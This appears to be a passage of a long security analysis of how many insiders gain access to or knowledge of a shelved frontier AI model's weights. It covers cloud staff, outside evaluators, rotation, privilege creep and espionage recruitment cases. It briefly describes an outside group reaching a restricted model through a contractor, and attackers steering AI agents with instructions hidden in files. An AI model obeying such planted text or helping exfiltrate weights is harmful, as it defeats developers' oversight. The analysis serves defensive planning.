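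The government had even outsourced some of the vetting to a private company, USIS, which checked Snowden's background in 2011. The Justice Department later accused USIS of sending the government hundreds of thousands of background checks without completing the required reviews, and the company's parent settled the case in 2015. The accusation does not show that Snowden's own check was deficient, and even a perfect one might not have predicted what he did. But an AI developer that relies on a cloud company's vetting may likewise be relying on a third firm it has never dealt with.

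The Snowden and Martin cases show that contractors with valid permissions could remove large amounts of data even from the NSA, which spends far more on secrecy than an AI company does. No one has proven that a foreign intelligence service recruited either man. Snowden acted on his own convictions, and prosecutors never showed that Martin gave his material to anyone. After Snowden's leak, the NSA announced that it would sharply reduce its number of system administrators.

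### Are Amazon's and Google's staff insiders?

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promised protection against corporate espionage teams but left "sophisticated" insiders out of scope, which led to a public dispute over whether cloud staff count as insiders. A critic argued in a forum post that Anthropic was probably breaking its promise. Amazon, Google and Microsoft own machines that process Anthropic's weights, and they compete with Anthropic. The critic argued that if a senior executive at one of these companies approved a theft, the company's specialists would have almost unlimited physical access to those machines.

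An Anthropic employee replied that this threat was outside the policy's scope because cloud staff with access to systems that process weights counted as sophisticated insiders. The critic answered that this reading exempted some 2,000 to 3,000 people, when most readers would have guessed 50 to 100. The critic added that it would also, absurdly, let Anthropic send unencrypted weights to a rival's chief executive without breaking its policy, because receiving them would make the executive an insider.

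The employee then said they had understood sophisticated insiders more narrowly, as people with authorised access to the weights themselves. Even after asking around, they were not sure why the policy referred to systems that process weights. They doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had such authorisation. Under that definition, a technician who could touch a machine but had no permission to read the weights would be an attacker the policy covered. The employee had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against such people, but said that the judgment was not theirs to make and that they did not know every detail of how the company had vetted its partners' security.

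The argument then turned mostly to hardware. Another participant pointed out that being near a server does not give anyone access to its data. Amazon's Nitro System, which underlies its cloud servers, gives Amazon employees no way to read a customer's data, and the security firm NCC Group had reviewed the design and found no gaps. The critic replied that attackers with unlimited physical access have a long record of defeating such protections. Anthropic had itself published a paper on what data centres would need to withstand physical attacks, and the critic inferred that current ones fell short.

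The participants never settled whether Anthropic was meeting its commitment. The critic did not think a theft was likely, and estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider one worth the risk in the following year. Others thought that was far too high, because a theft would be a serious crime and could ruin a company whose customers trust it with their data.

The narrower definition makes more sense, but the policy's wording fits the broader one better. The question about hardware matters more for a hold. A foreign intelligence service wouldn't need an executive's approval or be deterred by harm to Amazon's share price. It could recruit a technician and supply the skills the technician lacks. The technician would still have to work on a machine without colleagues noticing, which is much harder than working on it with an executive's protection. Cloud staff have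 path knowledge at most, unless the encryption fails against someone who can open the machine, in which case some of them are access holders in practice.

### How outsiders reached Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, outsiders gained access to a restricted Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, through a contractor. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few members of a private online forum had been using the model regularly since the day Anthropic announced its limited release. They proved it with screenshots and a live demonstration. Bloomberg's source said the group had not used it for cybersecurity work, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

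The group combined information and access from two outside companies. Fortune (2026) reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group also knew about Anthropic's past practices from data that other hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that supplies training work for AI. The Next Web reported that the group apparently guessed the model's web address from the format Anthropic used for its other models. Knowing the format would have been of little use without some form of permission, and a contractor with permission might not have known the model's address.

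They could only use the model, since a web address for a running model does not let anyone download its weights. Anthropic said it was investigating access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence of any effect on its own systems. This is very probably the April breach by data-labelling contractors that the company described in its August risk report, since the dates, the model and the involvement of contractors match. According to that report, nobody had reached the weights.

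Ending all outside use would close this route, but the incident shows how quickly people can combine knowledge of paths from one supplier with access from another. The group still had access when Bloomberg published its report two weeks after the announcement, even though the model was one of the most closely restricted in the industry.

### Why a verified hold adds people

Rivals and governments may want proof that a developer has shelved a model, which usually means giving outsiders access. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that every frontier company give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others followed. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its models and how it trains them. He called this the key step for making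 promises to slow down verifiable, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Anthropic's first announced partner for embedded evaluation was the consulting company Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that embedded evaluators will be able to observe models during training, follow decisions about them and talk directly to employees. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. The announcement also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should be able to see.

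Anthropic published *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) in October. The company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. It was also working with SecureBio, another evaluator, and was in early talks with several organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. The METR team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on equipment the company supplies, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can redact sensitive material in agreed categories and decides which material falls into them.

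Other companies may also use outside evaluators. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight and says the White House was considering making them binding. The signers promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Basu (2026) summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

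The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Amodei also wants embedded evaluators written into law. Under such a law, a developer might have little say over which evaluators came in or how often they changed.

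Six evaluators add little to a group of 200 access holders, but they could matter a great deal for a shelved model with fewer insiders. Suppose 20 employees guard it and the developer replaces 35% of them each year. After five years, 55 employees will have held the job. If three outside organisations each keep six evaluators inside and replace half of them each year, 63 evaluators will have had access by then. These figures are illustrative, but they show that current and former evaluators could come to outnumber the current and former staff they check on.

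Some critics want more evaluators than this. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has only the authority that Anthropic can take away. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges is worried about independence, but these ties also matter for secrecy. A spy who befriended people at such a centre could meet insiders from several companies without going near their offices. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors, though her own firm sells such assessments. Adding another layer of inspectors to check the auditors would create more insiders.

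Attackers also target the organizations that employ evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and spent a substantial amount of its credit on public models. In May, others systematically probed its public-facing systems and tried to get internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes neither group reached sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and increased its security spending. Having evaluators work on Anthropic's equipment should keep many sensitive files off METR's systems, although the evaluators will still remember what they have read.

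Outside evaluators read a great deal of confidential material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The people who saw the evidence still know what was redacted, and a foreign intelligence service that reads the report learns that they know something valuable.

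### Checking a hold without access to the weights

Many of Anthropic's own employees cannot read the weights, so "employee-like access" does not have to include them. According to EconoTimes, METR's team can use internal tools with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessors. Copying the weights would require far more access than that.

Some tests require more access than an ordinary chat window provides. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, has said that reproducing a test may require a model's weights. Researchers looking for hidden behaviour may need to study a model's internal activity or train it further. An evaluator who relies entirely on the developer's tools also has to trust that those tools show the right model.

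During a hold, evaluators mainly need to check whether the developer has kept its promise. They can do this without reading the weights, by examining access logs, records of what the company's chips are running and lists of approved requests, and by interviewing staff in private. Arms control has a precedent for this. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles while covers hid the warheads themselves.

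Evaluators can also confirm, without having a copy of the weights, that the file has stayed the same. The developer runs the weights through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and gives the evaluators the string. Changing one number in the weights would produce a different string, and nobody can reconstruct the weights from the string. A year later, the evaluators watch the developer repeat the calculation and check that the two strings match. To make sure that the first string belongs to the right model, they would also need to see a machine load that same file and run tests on it. Neither a matching string nor having the weights would show that nobody has made another copy.

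For deeper tests, evaluators can write the code and have the developer's staff run it on isolated machines and release only the results. The evaluators then have to trust the staff to run the code as written, unless they can watch in person. The developer could instead let evaluators run their own code on machines that hold the weights. In practice this could make them access holders, because a skilled person with that much freedom might find a way to get data out.

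The case for withholding the weights from evaluators is therefore strong when they only need to verify a hold, and weaker when they are also studying whether the model is safe. A developer could give a few evaluators access to the weights for a few weeks, and give the rest only the access they need to verify the hold. Even those without the weights would join the pool of insiders, however, because to check who can reach the weights, they have to learn who those people are and how the developer guards the file.

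International verification would make this harder. If the United States and China agreed to hold back their most capable models, each would want people it trusted to inspect the other's companies, and each would suspect the other's inspectors of spying. That suspicion would be reasonable, since a government that wanted the weights before the agreement would presumably still want them afterwards. Such an agreement would be much easier to reach if inspectors could work without access to the weights.

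## Rotating duties and access that is never removed

The number of people who have had access to a held model would grow even if the developer stopped hiring, kept all of its staff and turned away every inspector. Employees take turns guarding and maintaining the model, and many keep permissions they no longer need. A replacement rate that counts only people whose main job involves the weights therefore misses some of this growth.

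### How people get access without changing jobs

AI companies publish very little about how they staff this work, so the examples here come from common practice at large computing operations. Engineers usually take turns being on call, often for a week. The person on call must be able to restart machines and read logs at night without waiting for a manager, so the company gives everyone on the roster broad permissions. If something breaks badly, or an alarm suggests an intruder, the engineer on call brings in anyone who might help. Someone who has never worked on the storage system may spend a night working on it. Dozens of colleagues may later read the written account of what went wrong, which can explain a weakness in detail.

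Audits spread path knowledge too. To show that the controls work, staff compile a file of permission lists, screenshots of settings and earlier test results for the auditors. If the auditing firm sends different people each year, the number who have read such a file keeps rising.

A hold of many years will probably also outlast the machines it started on, since companies commonly replace servers after about five or six years. The developer then has to copy the weights to new machines, check the copy and destroy the old disks. During the move, it must guard two sets of machines, and a project team needs access to both.

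If a company encrypts the weights, someone has to look after the key. The company can split the key into shares held by five employees, any three of whom can rebuild it, so that no custodian can use it alone. But custodians change jobs and take long leave, and they have to be replaced. If the company hands the old share to the successor instead of making new shares, the former custodian may have kept a copy that still works. Three former custodians who kept copies could then rebuild the key without any current employee, although they would still need the encrypted file.

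Companies also keep emergency accounts with sweeping permissions for when the normal login system fails, and anyone who has used one may remember its password. An audit of US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), summarised by the homeland security trade publication HSToday, shows how long passwords can go unchanged. The auditors looked at service accounts, which programs use to log in to other programs. Department policy required the agency to change these accounts' passwords every year, but 653 passwords were more than a year old and 338 were more than five years old. An administrator who learned one of those 338 could have changed jobs several times and still known a current password.

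### How many people a rota exposes

Suppose a company fills k posts each month by drawing at random from S eligible employees. Each employee has a k/S chance of getting a post in a given month, and so a (1 − k/S)^n chance of getting none in n months. Everyone else has held a post at least once, and their expected number is:

S(1 − (1 − k/S)^n)

With 12 posts and 600 eligible employees, each employee has a 2% chance of getting a post each month. The chance of getting none in 36 months is 0.98^36, or about 48%, so after three years about 310 of the 600 have held a post. If two fixed teams of 12 alternated instead, 24 employees would have held one. The table compares these two arrangements with some others, all with 12 posts and no staff turnover.

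| How the company fills the 12 posts | People who have held one after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly, in strict turn, from 600 people | 144 | 432 | 600 |
| Monthly, at random, from 600 people | 129 | 310 | 421 |
| Every three months, at random, from 600 people | 47 | 129 | 199 |
| Monthly, at random, from 60 people | 56 | 60 | 60 |
| Monthly, alternating two fixed teams | 24 | 24 | 24 |

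Assigning duties in strict rotation is fairer to employees than assigning them at random, but it gives more people access because nobody serves twice until everyone has served once. Real rosters probably give fewer people access than either method, since managers tend to choose people with experience. Longer terms slow the growth in the number of people with access, but a shorter list of eligible people limits that number permanently.

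Turnover raises all of these figures. If the company replaced 35% of its staff each year, the two fixed teams would have included 49 people after three years, and the random monthly draw would have reached about 340. The gap would still be large, and some of it would remain even after old knowledge went stale. With d = 0.5, as before, about 180 of the 310 people would still know something that could help a thief.

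These people's usefulness to a thief depends on the post. All 310 have been access holders if it includes permission to read the weights, but they have path knowledge if it only involves watching alarms. A company can therefore rotate people through some jobs much more safely than others.

### Why banks rotate staff anyway

Banks move people between jobs partly as a security measure. Toshihide Iguchi, a bond trader at the New York branch of Japan's Daiwa Bank, hid losses for about 11 years, until he confessed in 1995 that they had reached $1.1 billion. He could do this because he also controlled the records of the bonds he traded. The next year the Federal Reserve advised banks to keep employees in sensitive positions away from work for at least two consecutive weeks a year. Someone else then answers the employee's calls and works with their records, so a fraud that needs daily attention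 tends to come to light. Jérôme Kerviel, whose hidden trades cost the French bank Société Générale €4.9 billion in 2008, had taken only a few days off the year before.

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, which collects cases from its members, has found that organisations with job rotation or compulsory leave typically lose less to a fraud and discover it sooner. This is only a correlation, and organisations careful enough to have such rules probably have other good controls too.

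Rotation can also discourage collusion. In a 2004 laboratory experiment, the economist Klaus Abbink had participants play either officials or potential bribers. When the pairs changed every round, bribes were smaller and officials made fewer corrupt decisions than when the pairs stayed the same. A briber who will never meet the official again cannot reward or punish them later.

Preventing collusion matters during a hold when two people have to approve access to the weights, as at Anthropic. If the same two managers approve every request, a thief has to recruit those two. If the system picks two approvers at random from a group of 24, a thief who had recruited two of the 24 would have a 1 in 276 chance of getting both on a given request, and each failed attempt would show a suspicious request to at least one honest approver.

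Rotation is less useful for detecting wrongdoing in a hold than in a bank. A trader has to keep hiding a loss for as long as it exists, but someone who has copied the weights has nothing more to do, so a replacement who arrives a month later may find nothing wrong. Rotation is more useful against a slow theft, because an employee who is moving the weights out in small pieces, or who has to keep switching off the same alarm, would have trouble continuing during two weeks of compulsory leave.

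A rough calculation shows how effective rotation would have to be to make up for a larger pool. If each person off duty is a tenth as dangerous as someone on duty, then after three years of random monthly draws, the 12 people on duty and 298 others are together as dangerous as about 42 people on duty. With two fixed teams, the equivalent is about 13. Random rotation would have to prevent or catch more than two-thirds of the thefts that the fixed teams would miss, and the record of bank fraud gives no reason to expect an effect that large. If people off duty were only a hundredth as dangerous, the required share would fall to about a fifth, and rotation might well be worth it.

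However, a company can get most of the benefit of rotation without a large pool. Rotation exposes fraud because another competent person does the job for a while, and that person can be the same deputy every year. Two teams of 12 can check each other's work each month, and the company can vary who works with whom. Drawing from hundreds of people makes sense mainly for posts that reveal little, or when the people on the list already know what they would learn in the post.

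### Permissions that pile up

Someone who changes jobs inside a company asks for new permissions at once, because they cannot work without them. Nobody hurries to remove the old ones, because they don't get in anyone's way. The old team may want the person to keep them for a few weeks to help with the handover, and then forget to have them removed. Managers make the problem worse when they ask for a newcomer to have the same access as a colleague who has collected permissions over ten years. Security specialists call this gradual build-up privilege creep.

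A person who moves to another job but can still read the weights still counts as an access holder here, even if the company believes they are a former insider. Leaving their access in place doesn't add to the total number of current and former insiders, but it means more of them could copy the weights today.

The best figures come from official audits of US government agencies. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, its internal watchdog, checked USCIS, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which are all part of the department. Nextgov's *Cracks in ICE’s access controls increase agency cyber risk, watchdog finds* (2023) gives the number of people who kept access at ICE and how long they kept it. HSToday's summaries give these figures for USCIS and FEMA.

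| Agency | People or accounts checked | Kept access too long | Kept it for weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 190 people who had left | 159 (84%), past the last day | 25, for at least 45 days |
| FEMA | About 350 accounts of people who had left | 263 (75%), past the last workday | Not given |
| USCIS | 297 people who had left | 98 (33%), past 24 hours | 48, for at least 22 days |

The percentages in the third column are not comparable, because USCIS had an extra day before the auditors counted an account as late. A delay of one night also matters little in a hold that lasts years. The figures for people who kept access for weeks, about 13% at ICE and 16% at USCIS, are more relevant.

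All of these people had left their agency. The evidence is weaker for people who changed jobs within one, but it also suggests that old access was not always removed. HSToday reports that 2,797 people moved between FEMA offices from October 2020 to January 2022, and that FEMA could not show that it had removed the permissions they no longer needed. FEMA may have removed some of them without keeping a record. HSToday's *OIG Finds Weaknesses in ICE’s IT and Network Access Controls* reports that the auditors recommended a process to identify everyone who had transferred at ICE, which suggests that the agency had no reliable list of them.

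FEMA's experience also suggests why job changes are harder to catch than departures. Supervisors were supposed to schedule the end of a leaver's access in advance, but they often relied on automatic backups that closed an account when the leaver's pay status changed or identity card became inactive. Those backups eventually closed 214 of the 263 late accounts. An employee who moves to another office still draws a salary and carries a valid card, so neither backup would end their old access.

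The Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, had a similar gap. Its inspector general looked at 153 employees who had stopped working in 2018 but had not yet formally left, for example because they were using up their holiday. According to MeriTalk's *Concerns Raised on IT Access After Separations at TVA*, more than 44% of them did not lose all their access on time, because the company had no way to report that someone still on the payroll had stopped working.

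Physical access can outlast a job as well. FEDagent's *DHS Lags on Deactivating Access for Former Employees, Contractors* describes an audit of the identity cards of 137,375 people who left the Department of Homeland Security between fiscal years 2018 and 2021. The department revoked 51% of the cards within its 18-hour deadline and 22% later, and it may never have revoked the other 27%. A card can stay active for up to six years, which is longer than many plausible holds.

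These rates probably overstate the problem for model weights. Most of the accounts in the audits were ordinary staff accounts, and a developer can watch a short list of access holders far more closely than a large agency watches its whole workforce. AI companies also have newer systems. But they reorganise often, and the three agencies fell short despite having written rules, deadlines and an inspector general. HSToday's *DHS Components that did not Consistently Restrict Access to Systems and Information* counted 24 recommendations still open when the inspector general summed up the three audits.

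Even a modest failure rate adds up over a long hold. Suppose 200 people have access to the weights, 30 of them move to other jobs in the company each year, and the company forgets to remove access for one in ten of those who move. After five years, up to 15 people have access they are not meant to have. If the company forgets one in three, up to 50 people do, and the company could have 250 people with access while believing it has 200.

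### OpenAI's shared repository and its security drive

Some companies let staff see so much that changing roles has little effect on their access. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cites five people who said that employees had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. In AsiaOne's reprint of the story, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), the five say that OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to the code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work.

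OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository contains neither all of its code nor the weights. If so, access to the shared repository did not make anyone an access holder. It could still have given people path knowledge if the repository included the code that manages storage and permissions, but neither OpenAI nor the former employees have said whether it did.

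The repository's size and complexity may once have protected it, because a thief would have struggled to find anything useful. AsiaOne notes that AI agents can now search that much material. According to a court filing, for example, the engineer charged with hiding a recorder in a conference room used an AI tool meant for employees to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. He has not been convicted. With a tool like this, an employee with broad permissions but little knowledge of the company can quickly learn what only long-serving staff used to know.

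In August 2026, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development at OpenAI, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI said 25% of its "product engineers" took part in its last security sprint. The two accounts very probably describe the same effort, despite the different job titles.

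A drive like this can widen exposure while it improves security. Engineers who repair access controls have to learn which ones are weak, and often need administrator rights to fix them. Nobody has reported what OpenAI let the reassigned engineers see. If a company had 1,000 such engineers and moved 250 of them, those 250 could learn about its weak points in one summer, which is more people than the 200 with access to the weights in the running example. They keep that knowledge when they return to their old work, and some may keep the administrator rights too.

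OpenAI announced on 2 November that researchers from Cathedral, a security company, would join its own teams in the next sprint and use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses. It also plans to more than quadruple what it pays outside researchers for reporting critical flaws.

The drive is still worthwhile, since foreign hackers may find an unfixed flaw without help. The danger comes from flaws that engineers find but the company doesn't fix. A developer planning a long hold would do well to finish such a drive before the hold begins, and to show each engineer only the flaws they have to fix.

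### Could AI agents do the rounds instead?

AI agents can already do much of this work, such as reading logs, restarting machines and checking copied files. If agents filled 9 of the 12 posts in the example and the company filled the other 3 each month from the same 600 people, about 99 people would have held a post after three years, instead of 310. Agents also don't resign or take a job with a rival, and a foreign intelligence service cannot offer them money.

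Someone still has to set an agent's permissions, change its instructions and take over when it fails. Anyone who can do this may be able to make the agent fetch the weights, so they count as access holders. Agents also keep detailed records of what they do, and a careless company could let hundreds of employees read them. An attacker may also be able to steer an agent without recruiting anyone, by hiding instructions in a file or log that it reads.

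Agents would therefore probably shrink the pool of human insiders, but only if the company also kept the group that controls the agents small. The choice of model to run the agents would also matter. A developer that is holding a model because it does not trust it could hardly have that model guard its own weights.

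## How intelligence services approach current and former staff

Someone with access to a held model may never learn that an intelligence service has noticed them. For those who do, the first sign is usually an offer of work from a friendly stranger. Counterintelligence agencies publish warnings about such offers, and court records show how several of them developed.

### From a first message to a paid source

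The warnings describe recruitment in five steps: finding a person with useful access, assessing them, building a relationship, asking for secrets, and managing the person afterwards. Each contact is an approach, so recruiting one person takes many.

Intelligence services can find people easily because many describe their jobs in public. In July 2025 Mike Burgess, the head of Australia's security service ASIO, said that more than 35,000 Australians indicated on a single networking site that they had access to sensitive information, and that nearly 2,500 of them mentioned a security clearance. Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean who pleaded guilty in a US court in 2020 to working for Chinese intelligence, advertised jobs at a fake consultancy and received more than 400 CVs. By his account, 90% came from US military and government personnel with clearances.

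Next, the service looks for a reason the person might cooperate. Yeo's handlers told him to find out whether people were unhappy at work or short of money. Ji Chaoqun, a student in Chicago, bought background reports for a Chinese intelligence officer on eight people, who had no way to notice this. Most of them worked for technology or defence companies.

The relationship often begins with harmless paid work. Yeo asked his contacts to write reports, supposedly for clients in Asia, and paid some of them $1,000 or more. A person who has accepted several payments finds it harder to refuse when the questions become more specific, and harder to tell an employer about the earlier payments.

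Xu Yanjun, the officer who used Ji, also pursued an engineer at GE Aviation, an American maker of aircraft engines. In 2017 his side invited the engineer to give a talk at a Chinese university and paid him a fee and his expenses. Xu used a false name. Some months later he asked the engineer for technical details, and then for a list of the files on his work laptop. By then the engineer was cooperating with the FBI. Belgian police arrested Xu in 2018 when he arrived for a meeting where he hoped to copy files, and an American court later sentenced him to 20 years in prison. A thief might ask an AI engineer for a similar file list, because it would show what is worth taking and where it is.

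Once someone has agreed to help, the service has to pay them, give them tasks and communicate with them without attracting attention. In a case announced in 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that Liren Lai flew from China to give Yuance Chen a phone for contacting the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Chen then allegedly met its officers in Guangzhou in April 2024 and March 2025 to discuss his pay and tasks. The 11 months between those meetings suggest that services can be patient at this stage. In a long hold, a service could keep paying an employee who cannot yet reach the weights and wait for a promotion or rota assignment that gives them access.

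British and American agencies publish similar lists of warning signs. The person making the approach is flattering but vague about the client, pays far too much for a short report, presses for a quick answer, and soon asks to move the conversation to a private messaging app. Other signs are an invitation to travel abroad at the client's expense and questions about colleagues, debts or internal procedures that the supposed job doesn't require.

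### Recruiters, investors and other covers

False recruiters are especially hard to spot in AI because real ones contact researchers so often. A researcher at a leading company may hear from several in a week, including some who offer very high pay and won't name their client at first. An approach that would seem odd to a naval engineer therefore looks ordinary to an AI researcher.

Intelligence services can pose as consultancies to approach former staff. Legitimate expert networks pay former employees by the hour to explain an industry to investors, so a request for a paid call is not in itself evidence of an intelligence approach. The caller might start with the market for AI chips, then ask how a particular company divides its computing clusters, who runs them, and how it decides who may use them. Someone posing as an investor in a former employee's start-up has an even better excuse for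 detailed questions, since investors normally examine a founder's technical claims before investing.

Conferences let an intelligence officer meet a target in person without giving an obvious reason for suspicion. The officer may pose as an academic or send a real one. Speaker lists also help the officer identify targets, because they show who works on what.

Some governments put pressure on people through their relatives. At a trial in 2023, American prosecutors proved that a Chinese campaign had tried to force a former official living in New Jersey to return to China. The people behind the campaign had flown his elderly father to the United States to deliver the demand. They wanted the man rather than secrets, but an intelligence service could use the same method to get secrets from an engineer. A threat may also be phrased as a favour, such as a promise that a brother's business licence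 or a parent's medical treatment will go smoothly.

A service can also send its own agent to apply for a job, so that it doesn't have to persuade an existing employee to help. The best-documented false applicants are North Koreans who use stolen identities to get remote IT jobs. Amazon's security chief said in December 2025 that the company had stopped more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants since April 2024. Most of these workers are after the salary, which goes largely to their government, though some have also stolen data and demanded money for it. The usual signs are a candidate who avoids meeting in person, a CV that matches someone else's, and a request to send the work laptop to an address where the candidate doesn't live. A trained agent with a genuine degree who applied under their real name would show none of these signs.

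### Official counts of online approaches

Several governments have published figures for approaches through LinkedIn and similar sites.

| Source of the figure | When | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| BfV, Germany's domestic intelligence service | December 2017 | More than 10,000 Germans contacted by Chinese intelligence through LinkedIn; the BfV had studied the fake profiles for nine months |
| French intelligence services, according to Le Figaro | October 2018 | About 4,000 people in France approached by Chinese intelligence, mainly through LinkedIn |
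| MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service | April 2021 | At least 10,000 British people approached over five years through fake profiles linked to hostile states |
| MI5 | October 2023 | More than 20,000 people in Britain approached online by Chinese agents |

These are counts of people contacted, many of them probably through a single message or a request to connect. None of the agencies said how many people replied or gave away information. The first British figure covers several hostile states and the second covers only China, so the apparent doubling is not a reliable growth rate. China has denied the accusations.

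The figures do show that a service can tolerate being ignored by thousands of the people it contacts. They don't include a separate rate for AI companies, because they cover whole countries and every sort of job. A few hundred people with access to a famous model would presumably each get more attention than the average LinkedIn user, and approaches to the same people would add up over a hold of several years.

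Newer official figures measure other things. In October 2025 MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, said that the number of people MI5 was investigating for involvement in state threats had risen by 35% in a year. State threats include sabotage and plots against dissidents as well as spying. The following month MI5 warned members of Parliament about the LinkedIn profiles of two supposed headhunters who it said were working for Chinese intelligence, but it gave no new total.

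### Why former staff attract approaches

People who have just left a job often say so publicly. They update their CVs, list their old projects and invite offers, and a foreign intelligence service can read all this as easily as an employer can. Their former company no longer monitors their computers or sees them every day, so a new phone, unexplained money or sudden trips abroad may go unnoticed. They can also legally sell their time, which current employees usually can't do.

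Money trouble and resentment can also make people easier to recruit. In April 2025, as the Trump administration was dismissing large numbers of federal employees, the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center and its partner agencies warned current and former government staff that foreign intelligence services, particularly China's, were posing as consulting firms, headhunters and think tanks to recruit them online. Engineers leaving a leading AI company are usually much richer than dismissed civil servants, so small payments tempt them less. But an engineer whose start-up is running out of money, or who has quarrelled bitterly with a former employer, could still be vulnerable to an approach.

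Kevin Mallory left government work in 2012 after a career that included the CIA. By early 2017 he was in debt and behind on his mortgage. A supposed headhunter contacted him on LinkedIn and introduced him to a man who claimed to work for a Shanghai think tank. Within about two months Mallory had travelled to Shanghai twice and come home with a phone adapted for secret messages. He used it to send classified documents, and wrote in one message, "Your object is to gain information, and my object is to be paid for." He received $25,000 in all.

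The FBI found that message because Mallory gave its agents the phone himself. He had told the CIA about his Chinese contacts, apparently to protect himself, and seemed surprised when old messages appeared on the screen. A court sentenced him to 20 years in prison in 2019.

Mallory's case shows that a service may still try to recruit someone five years after they leave. However, he had kept classified documents, so Chinese intelligence was paying for those as well as for what he remembered. A former AI employee who had returned or deleted every file would have less to sell.

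Former staff can be valuable to a foreign government for what they remember, as the recruitment of Western military pilots shows. In October 2022, Britain's Ministry of Defence said that up to 30 retired British pilots had gone to China to train members of its armed forces. Recruiters, working partly through a flying school in South Africa, had offered about £240,000 a year. The pilots could explain how Western air forces fight without taking any documents, and British law at the time made it difficult to stop them. In June 2024, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly warned that the recruitment was continuing.

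Both cases involve government secrets, and it is uncertain how well they apply to AI. The buyer wants a pilot's habits and judgment. An engineer who trained a frontier model could likewise teach a foreign laboratory how to train a better one, but could not reproduce the weights from memory.

### What a recruited former insider can supply

The most obvious thing a former insider can offer is knowledge of how to reach the model, which a service could use to plan a break-in or decide what kind of employee to recruit next. Former insiders can also identify and describe the people who have access. An outsider might learn from LinkedIn that someone works on storage systems, but a former colleague may also know that she approves access requests and thinks the company cheated her out of a promotion.

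A former employee may be more useful to an intelligence service for introducing it to current staff than for naming them. People are more likely to answer a friend they used to work with than a stranger, and the friend can offer a job or a consulting contract without arousing suspicion. After Ahmad Abouammo left Twitter in 2015, he kept asking former colleagues to help with requests from a Saudi official who had paid him. A jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia.

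Ron Rockwell Hansen, a former officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, tried to buy secrets from someone who still had access. He began meeting Chinese intelligence officers regularly in 2014, and they paid him hundreds of thousands of dollars, partly for what he collected at conferences. From 2016 he asked a DIA officer for classified information to sell to the Chinese officers, and explained how to copy it without getting caught and how to hide the money. The DIA officer reported him and then worked with the FBI, which arrested Hansen in 2018 on his way to catch a flight to China. He received ten years in prison.

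Hansen could no longer get the material himself, so he needed a colleague's help, and the colleague exposed him. A former AI insider is in a similar position, because knowing where the weights are doesn't give them access. A service relying on employees would usually still need at least one willing person with access. Under Anthropic's two-person rule, it would also need a second approver who was dishonest or easy to fool.

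A former insider could supply the weights without help only if something had already gone wrong, such as the insider taking a copy before leaving or the company forgetting to remove their access. More often, they would make it easier for a service to recruit a current employee or direct a hacking team. This is still a serious contribution, especially if the hackers are already in the network and only need to know which machine to look for.

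### What has happened at AI companies

The most detailed public case concerns Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025 and is accused of hiding a recorder in one of its conference rooms. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found the device around 30 September in a USB port on the back of a television. It was concealed in toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted. Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments, and Alfozan was not authorized to attend those discussions. The FBI arrested him on 9 October. He is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations.

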